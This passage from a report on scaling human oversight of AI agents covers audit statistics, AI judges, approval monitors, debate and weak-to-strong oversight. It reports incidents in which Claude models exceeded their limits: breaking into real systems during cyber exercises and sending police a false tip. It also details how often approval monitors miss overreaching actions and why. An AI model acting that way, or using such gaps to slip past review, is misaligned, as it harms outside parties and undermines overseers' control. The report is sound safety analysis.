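or 50 years of full-time work. Keeping up during the run would have taken about 3,500 people reading without a break. Each agent produced about 870 words a minute, over three times as many as one person could read, so a supervisor who insisted on reading everything couldn't have kept up with a single agent. Even these figures are optimistic, because few people read formal mathematics at the speed of ordinary prose. The finished proof alone has nearly 1.9 million lines, which at five seconds a line would take about 2,600 hours.

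Nobody had to read the proof because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. An agent that took a wrong turn could only waste time. People still needed to know that the agents had proved the right statement without adding extra assumptions. For the September proof, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

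Because Lean checks the proof but not the agents' conduct, Anthropic kept the November team off the internet and had automated monitors review its actions. The agents needed no contact with a person during the run, so the fan-out formula sets no limit on their number. The fantasy game that 80 agents built still needed a person to play it, because no program could test whether it was good.

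## How many checks does it take to find rare failures?

When no program can check everything a group of agents does, a company can have people audit a random sample of runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, the auditors need to check about 30,000 runs without finding a failure. That figure assumes each audit is independent evidence, but copies of one model in one environment tend to fail together, which can raise the number of audits needed about elevenfold.

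### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all runs contain a failure, and reviewers audit *n* runs at random. Each audit comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is below *p*. Setting it to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

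because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Turned around, *n* clean audits bound the failure rate at about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For one failure in 10,000 runs, the exact answer is 29,956 audits.

The rule applies only to samples with no failures. If reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 audits to make the same claim.

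The table converts audits to hours using three audit lengths. Five minutes is an assumption for a short run by a single agent, 27 minutes is the time experts spent on each failed group run in the Who&When dataset, and four hours is the earlier rough estimate for a run with ten agents.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits | Hours at 5 minutes | Hours at 27 minutes | Hours at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
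| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 135 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 1,350 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 13,500 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 | 1.35 million | 12 million |

At $150 an hour for experts, 30,000 audits cost about $2 million at 27 minutes each and $18 million at four hours each. The Who&When experts already knew that each run had failed. Confirming that a run is clean could take longer, because the reviewer has to check the whole run instead of stopping at a mistake.

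These numbers don't depend on how many runs the agents complete. 30,000 audits support the same claim about a million runs or a billion, but at one failure in 10,000, a billion runs contain 100,000 failures. A company may care more about that total than about the rate. If a month's runs contain ten failures and reviewers audit a share *f* of the runs, they miss all ten with probability (1 − *f*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 26%. Ruling out 100 failures with the same confidence requires auditing about 3% of the runs. To show that the total is below a fixed limit, the company has to audit a fixed share of the runs, so the number of audits grows as fast as the agents' activity.

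### Runs that fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, and in one environment they usually also have the same instructions, tools and configuration errors. A situation that makes one copy fail will often make others fail too, in the same way that many of the agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment chose the same branch name. Runs that share a model and an environment therefore form a cluster.

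The correlation ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are. For rare failures, it is roughly the chance that a second run from a cluster failed, given that a first one did. If the variance of one result is σ², the variances of *k* results from a cluster add up to *k*σ², and their correlations add another *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². The total is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times what *k* independent results would give, so *n* audits are worth only

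$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 audits per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. Then 30,000 clean audits count as about 2,750 and rule out only rates above one in 920. Ruling out one in 10,000 takes 327,000.

| Audits per cluster | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 32,700 | 57,000 | 165,000 |
| 100 | 59,700 | 327,000 | 1.5 million |

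The formula is exact for the variance of an estimated rate but only approximate for a series of clean audits. Suppose one environment in 1,000 has a fault that makes 10% of its runs fail. The overall failure rate is again one in 10,000, and ρ is about 0.1. A hundred audits in a faulty environment will almost certainly reveal the fault, but reviewers have to sample about 3,000 environments to be 95% sure of including a faulty one. At 100 audits per environment, they need about 300,000 audits in total, slightly fewer than the formula gives. At ten per environment, they need about 46,000 audits.

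So reviewers should spread their audits over as many environments as possible. If a company has only 50 environments and ρ = 0.1, its audited runs never count as more than 50/0.1 = 500 independent ones, however many it audits, and the bound stays above one in 170. This limit applies to claims about new environments. If the agents will only work in those 50, the company can audit each one thoroughly.

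Real incidents do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. For any one failed run, eight of the other 42 also failed, or 19%. The test became public because so much went wrong, so this figure overstates ρ for ordinary work, but it makes a value of 0.1 look plausible.

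In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The four incidents comprised seven runs, four of which were of the same exercise and attacked the same target. One outside partner had built all the exercises.

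### Why a group run counts as one audit

When agents work together, it makes sense to count the whole group run as one check, even for a run as large as the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent's actions depend on what the others did, so reviewing the records of ten agents from the same run does not give ten independent checks. Some failures, such as price-fixing, also become visible only when a reviewer reads several agents' records together.

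Group runs that share a model and an environment also form clusters. At four hours per run, 327,000 audits would take 1.3 million hours, or about 650 people working for a year. That is nearly 3% of the hours the whole data industry's spending could buy at $100 an hour, and it would cover one claim about one system. With ten audits per environment instead of 100, the total falls to 228,000 hours. A new model or a major change to the tools may alter the failure rate, in which case the count has to start again.

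### Auditing the riskiest runs

Reviewers can find failures with fewer audits if they focus on the runs most likely to fail. Suppose a program flags the 5% of runs that involve something sensitive, such as a payment or a deletion, and these runs contain 90% of all failures. If one in 10,000 runs fails overall, then one in 556 flagged runs fails. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure, reviewers would need to audit about 1,700 flagged runs, compared with 30,000 runs chosen at random.

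The saving depends entirely on the assumption that failures are concentrated in the flagged runs. Without that assumption, all the failures could be in the other 95% of runs. Ruling that out takes 28,500 clean audits of unflagged runs, and ruling out that they are all in the flagged runs takes another 1,500, which brings the total back to 30,000. Sampling by risk is a good way to find failures, but it proves that they are rare only if someone has tested the flagging program on failures found by other means.

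Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents shows how such a program can miss some. The company first had an AI agent search the transcripts of about 141,000 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agent found three of the incidents, which spanned six runs. People auditing at random would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts (39%) for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. But the search did not cover some other runs with internet access, and these contained the fourth incident.

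Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as severe. People would have needed 767,000 hours to review them at five minutes each, and five minutes is far too short for runs like the seven in question, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

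### Stopping early

Reviewers can look at the result after each audit and stop once they know enough, instead of fixing the number of audits in advance. This is called sequential testing, and it saves the most audits when an agent is bad. If one run in 1,000 fails, reviewers who wanted to see 30,000 audits without a failure will find one after 1,000 on average, and can then send the agent back to its developers.

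Sequential testing reduces the number of audits needed to reject a bad agent, but not the number needed to approve a good one. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 still takes 30,000 audits without a failure, because an agent that fails that often would be too likely to pass a shorter series by luck.

It also assumes that the failure rate stays constant during the test and that the company sets its stopping rule beforehand. Suppose a developer responds to every failure with a repair and a fresh series of 30,000 audits, but the repairs don't work and the rate stays at one in 10,000. Each series still has a 5% chance of finding no failures, so the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten series.

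### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that no test has produced yet. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that leads to a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will probably look harmless if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability is still useful for predicting failures.

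The method looks at how this probability rises among the worst queries. If *Q*(*n*) is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst of *n* queries, then for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-s}$$

where *c* and *s* are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. Another tenfold increase should cut it to 2.25, and one more to about 1.7. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 49 attempts.

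Most of the experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time. The method also predicted well whether models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what an agent does during a long run.

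The forecast assumes that the test is large enough for its ten worst queries to show the shape of the extreme tail, and that the deployment brings the same mix of queries as the test. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, and they didn't test what happens when the mix changes. New partners and environments could easily change the mix for a group of agents.

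The method also saves human work only when a program can recognise the failure. In most experiments, the researchers read the probability of a specific dangerous sentence directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 answers per query and had a program search them for keywords. If people had to judge 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries, they would make 100,000 judgements, over three times as many as the rule of three requires. Checking for a failure such as collusion would also require repeating whole group runs and reading each one.

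### How long failures go unnoticed

A small audit programme can take months to find a failure that happens every day. If agents complete 10,000 runs a day, one of which fails, and reviewers audit 1% at random, they find the first failure after 100 days on average. For a 95% chance of finding one, they need about 300 days. If the failure happens only once, they have a 1% chance of seeing it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or got around a restriction. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal effects. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

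The model sent the tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on the Wednesday before the story appeared. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

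The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A reviewer who only compared the run with its instructions might have passed it. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the failures they read, ruling out a failure rate *p* takes about 3/(*s · p*) clean audits. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers who miss half the failures therefore need 60,000 clean audits instead of 30,000. When *s* is close to zero for some kind of failure, clean audits provide almost no evidence that it is rare. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of the cybersecurity incidents, because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

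METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has similar doubts about Anthropic's methods. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

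A company can estimate *s* by planting known failures among the runs that reviewers audit. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the number of audits needed rises from 30,000 to 50,000. Real failures may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so even 50,000 could be too few.

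## How much human judgement can AI feedback and automatic checks replace?

AI judges and programs can give nearly all the individual verdicts on what agents do, but people still have to decide what counts as good and test whether the AI judges and programs apply that standard correctly. Testing an excellent AI judge can take about 40 human labels, while testing a mediocre one can take more labels than judging the agent directly. Some questions about groups of agents have no automatic check, such as whether sellers who charge the same price are colluding.

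### What people still write

The best-known early use of AI feedback in place of human comparisons is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic had previously paid crowdworkers to mark the more harmful of two replies. For Constitutional AI, its researchers wrote a short list of principles instead. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles, and a model then applied the same principles to choose the less harmful of two replies. People still compared replies for helpfulness.

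Developers now use AI judges much more widely. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, lists uses such as comparing models, providing rewards for reinforcement learning and filtering synthetic data. People still write the principles and label a calibration set, a sample of outputs on which developers compare the AI judge's verdicts with human ones. The comparison matters because a judge may interpret a principle differently from the people who wrote it.

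Even the labels used to calibrate an AI judge can come mostly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 folders of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. An AI judge that agrees with these labels is mostly agreeing with another model, and the paper acknowledges this as a real weakness.

With an automatic check, people write a specification and a program applies it to every attempt. For the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the main specification was the statement of one theorem. Ordinary software is harder to specify. Tests might show that a booking program never gives two companies the same slot, but miss that one company can take every slot, because nobody thought to forbid it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends using deterministic checks alongside AI judges. An agent can't change the result of such a check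 through persuasion, but it can exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

Experts still have to write a rubric's criteria, and AI judges may apply those criteria differently than the experts would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster judges called decision models. Both kinds tended to give lower scores than human raters did, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. One possible reason is that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric, which an expert would then have to write down. Another is that the judges tend to avoid top scores. The paper's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

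*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that executives face, relied on expert evaluators and concluded that human evaluation is the best way to assess such open-ended work. It also notes that adding newer models becomes impractical once the same experts are no longer available. A good written rubric would preserve at least part of their judgement.

### How many labels it takes to calibrate a judge

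Suppose an AI judge marks each run as a success or a failure. It accepts a share *s* of the runs that really succeeded and a share *α* of those that really failed. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the judge accepts a share

$$q = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

With *s* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.3, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating *s* and *α* from runs that people have also labelled, then applying the formula on the right.

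An AI judge can mark so many runs that only the human sample limits the accuracy. If people label a random sample, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues implies that the number of labels for a margin of ±ε at 95% confidence is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\theta\,s(1-s) + (1-\theta)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{(s-\alpha)^2}$$

A second method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's verdicts to reduce the random error in the average of the human labels. At best, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

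The table applies both methods to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with a margin of ±5 percentage points.

| Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Human labels, correction formula | Human labels, prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI judge | no AI judge | 246 | 246 |
| 90% | 30% | 487 | 163 |
| 90% | 10% | 216 | 115 |
| 95% | 10% | 119 | 80 |
| 98% | 5% | 45 | 38 |

A margin of ±1 point takes 25 times as many labels as a margin of ±5. If labelling each group run takes 27 minutes, using the judge in the fourth row with the better method cuts the human work for a ±5 estimate from 111 hours to 36. That is a useful reduction, but the remaining hours still require experts.

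The correction formula still has an advantage when the labelled runs are old. It works even if the agent's success rate has changed since those runs, as long as the judge's two acceptance rates have not. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the success rate changes in this way.

Using real AI judges with the correction formula often saves no human labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using the judge would have required fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on questions with images. The best pairing would have saved 31% of the labels.

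A judge's high accuracy didn't reliably mean that it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5.

Developers can also skip the human sample and trust the judge's raw scores. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement, this risk is highest when the judge agrees with people almost perfectly. In one demonstration, scores from a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters showed a difference that looked highly significant but wasn't real.

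One calibration set may not be enough for comparing several agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's calibration may not hold equally well for every model it compares. If a developer needs 80 human labels for each agent, comparing 20 agents takes 1,600 labels.

Calibration also corrects only the average, so it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose 100 of a million runs fail, and an AI judge flags 90 of those along with 1% of the good runs. People then have to read about 10,000 false alarms to find the 90 failures. That is about a hundredth of the reading they would do without the judge, but they don't see the ten failures it missed.

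### When the judge and the agent make the same mistake

The main objection to AI feedback is that a judge can't correct errors it shares with the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

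An AI judge's own mistakes can make its scores too high or too low. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down stronger models when they were right and it was wrong. So a judge that works well today may start to penalise an agent's correct answers once the agent becomes more capable than the judge.

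*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study still favoured similar models after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

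Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither tested the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, so shared errors could be more common now than these figures suggest. But multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because they give every model the same few wrong answers to choose from.

Using a judge from another model family helps with favouritism but probably not much with shared errors. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. On the second leaderboard, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found correlated errors across vendors.

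A second judge adds less than its accuracy suggests when it tends to miss the same failures as the first. Two judges that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 5% if the second missed half of the failures that the first missed.

Human spot checks are a better safeguard because people can catch errors that all the models share. They are most useful on runs that every AI judge passed. If people audit 300 such runs and find no failures, the rule of three rules out a failure rate above 1% with about 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model on tasks with known answers, which would also reveal shared errors if they are common. Both approaches need many checks to find rare shared errors.

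More encouragingly, Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model labelled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two made different mistakes. Developers choosing AI judges for training may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes from the model being trained.

### Automated approval in coding tools

Coding tools already use AI judges to replace users' approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, one model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

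| Test | Actions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The second row matters most and is the least certain. With nine misses out of 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

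People still provide a good deal of input to this system. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what to block, companies can list the systems they trust, and the user's words determine what the agent may do. When the lead agent delegates a task, the helper receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so the model also reviews the task when it is handed over and the helper's actions when the result comes back.

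Ordinary users are a weak standard of comparison. In a later study, Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the approval prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. After 50 or more prompts, the share that testers stopped fell to about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would.

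The two checks overlapped heavily. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring a person to approve everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who read carefully would stop more, and Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Harder tests produce very different miss rates. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases for Anthropic, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened auto mode. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of another test, reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%. The test's tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and some of the actions were of types that auto mode allows without review, but it still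 missed 70% of the actions of types it does review. A company has to label some of its own agents' actions to find out whether any of these rates applies to them.

Cursor, another coding tool, has an equivalent reviewing model. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that this model blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption for the user. After a block, agents can often find a safer route without asking anyone. At the 7% rate, users would still be interrupted in about 70,000 of every million chats. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous actions get through.

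Cursor tested the model on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, plus invented dangerous cases. When Cursor changed the categories of behaviour the model should recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set. Automated approval therefore requires recurring human work even if nobody clicks "allow". All the rates for auto mode and Cursor's tool except besthub.dev's come from companies that sell these tools.

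### Debate between models

Debate is meant to reduce how much a person has to read. One model defends an answer, a second looks for a flaw, and a person judges only the point on which the models disagree. For example, if one model drafts a long contract and the second objects to one clause, the person reads only that clause.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the number of human judgements can stay fixed however long the task is. In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. One model writes out every step of its reasoning, a second names one step as wrong, and a person checks that step. An honest model can always win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

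Human answers usually vary, so the main theorem allows for chance. Suppose the first model is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and it excludes one study as flawed. It has to predict what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the second model objects, many people answer that question, and the first model loses if its prediction was too far off. The number of human answers grows with *K*², where *K* limits how much the final result can change when human judgements shift slightly. The number of answers doesn't depend on the number of steps.

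"Fixed" does not mean small. With the constants in the published protocol, the number of answers is

$$192 \times (150K)^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20{,}000{,}000 \times K^2$$

The figure is so high because the first model's prediction must be accurate to within about 1/600 when *K* is 1. Nobody has tuned these constants for practical use. Estimating a share to within ten percentage points takes only about 100 people.

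The theorem also depends on strong assumptions:

- A person could in principle verify the whole argument by checking every step.
- Both models can predict human judgements very accurately.
- Human answers may vary at random, but they aren't systematically wrong.
- *K* is small. In the worst case it grows with the number of steps, and debate then saves nothing.

Each training example needs its own debate, so the method mainly lowers *t*, the time per judgement, by giving people less to read. After training, the protocol uses no human judgement, and users accept the first model's answer unless the second finds a flaw.

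In a follow-up, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge needs to read. For a calculation with about a million simple logical operations, 23 bits are enough: 20 to locate the alleged mistake and three for the values needed to check it. This result assumes all-powerful debaters.

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false, but the honest model may be unable to point out which, because finding out could take far too much computing.

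*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with bad arguments whose flaws neither model can locate. One model, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim until a person judges the last one. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, so it gains almost nothing from a bad argument.

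However, the protocol rejects some correct arguments because it requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of their parts don't overturn the conclusion. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. An argument that requires all fifty of its uncertain steps to hold is unstable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which was caused by a wrong definition of stability in an earlier version.

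Training could also be slow. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where ρ now measures how sensitive the argument is and *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, as in the drug example, and ten levels, this minimum is about 1/4,000,000. If actual rewards were close to this minimum, a model would need an enormous number of training debates, each ending with a human judgement.

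### Weak overseers and strong agents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They described general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, from Chatbot Arena. They then estimated how often oversight succeeds when the stronger model leads by 400 points, a gap at which the weaker player would normally win one contest in eleven.

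| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is hardly better than the results for the other games, because guessing in debate gives 50%. Success in the other three games keeps falling as the gap widens further.

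These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so if three steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time.

The trends are less discouraging than the table. In debate, Mafia and the wargames, overseers improved faster with general ability than their opponents did. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer would therefore have a better chance if both models were strong than if both were weak. The reverse held for hidden faults in code, though stronger models mostly wrote more faults that worked and didn't hide them any better. The models date from 2025 or earlier and were only playing roles, so the percentages are a poor forecast for current agents.

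### Group judgements without an automatic check

Once somebody has written a rule for a group of agents, a program can enforce it. The program can stop two agents from editing the same file or limit how many slots one company books, but some judgements can't be written as rules like these.

People still have to play the agents' fantasy game to find out whether it is good, and they have to work out whether sellers with identical prices are colluding.

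Omissions are also hard to check automatically. In Anthropic's voting experiments, the researchers knew which fact an agent had failed to share because they had handed out the facts, but in real work there is usually no list of the facts each agent has.

Some harms are visible only when many owners' decisions are viewed together. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Each employer's list would look normal to a reviewer. A program could count the excluded applicants if all 20 employers shared their decisions, but a person would have to judge how many of them were simply unqualified.

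Debate does not easily fill these gaps, because it needs an argument that a person could check step by step. A model defending a group against a charge of collusion may be able to point only to a pattern across thousands of ordinary actions, not to any single step.

AI judges can answer all of these questions, but calibrating them requires human labels on the same questions, and experts often disagree about how to judge multi-agent runs. Only the principals can say whether they accept a compromise between them, so those labels have to come from them.

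## Can human feedback grow as fast as agent activity?

Human feedback can keep up only if people judge a shrinking share of what agents do. Judging by token counts, AI activity has been growing about tenfold a year. If the hours people spend on feedback double each year, the feedback per unit of activity falls by 80% a year. A company may have several years before it runs short of reviewers if its agents work independently on tasks that programs can check, but less than a year if its agents interact in groups.

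### The forecasting model

The inequality *g · J · t + N · a · f · u ≤ H* becomes easier to forecast if its terms are grouped by what makes them grow:

$$S \cdot j \cdot t \;+\; A \cdot c \cdot u \;\le\; H$$

For teaching, *S* is the number of distinct situations that people must judge in a year, *j* is the number of judgements per situation, and *t* is the hours per judgement. For checking, *A* is the number of hours agents run, *c* is the number of checks per agent-hour, including escalations and audits, and *u* is the hours per check. *H* is still the number of hours reviewers can supply.

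Extra copies of an agent still add only to the checking term, but an agent that starts a new kind of work, such as negotiating refunds, adds to *S* as well.

### How fast agent activity is growing

AI companies rarely publish agent-hours, so forecasters have to rely on token counts. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The figure for all providers comes from the newsletter Exponential View, which puts the total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

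Other figures vary widely around that rate. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports on traffic through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. CGTN (2026) cites China's National Data Bureau on daily use nationwide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but saw far more in the first quarter, according to the investment site I/O Fund.

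| Measure | Reported change | Rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens, all providers | about 10-fold in a year | 10-fold | Epoch AI |
| tokens, Google's API | up 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion a minute | 3.8-fold if it continues | Rijo |
| tokens, China | 100 billion a day in early 2024, 140 trillion in March 2026 | about 30-fold | CGTN |
| revenue and usage, Anthropic | first quarter of 2026 | 80-fold, annualised | I/O Fund |
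| capacity of the world's AI chips | trend | 3.4-fold | Epoch AI |

The two highest rates are the least useful for a forecast. Annualised growth of 80-fold means usage roughly tripled in one quarter, which few companies could repeat for long. China's count started from a very small base, and a single assistant, ByteDance's Doubao, accounts for about 86% of the latest total. The API figure is the newest and well below tenfold, though it excludes Google's own search and apps.

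Hardware may also slow growth. The 3.4-fold rate is for running a model of fixed size. If demand keeps growing faster than this, Epoch AI expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The shortage would affect agents most, because their long records use a lot of capacity.

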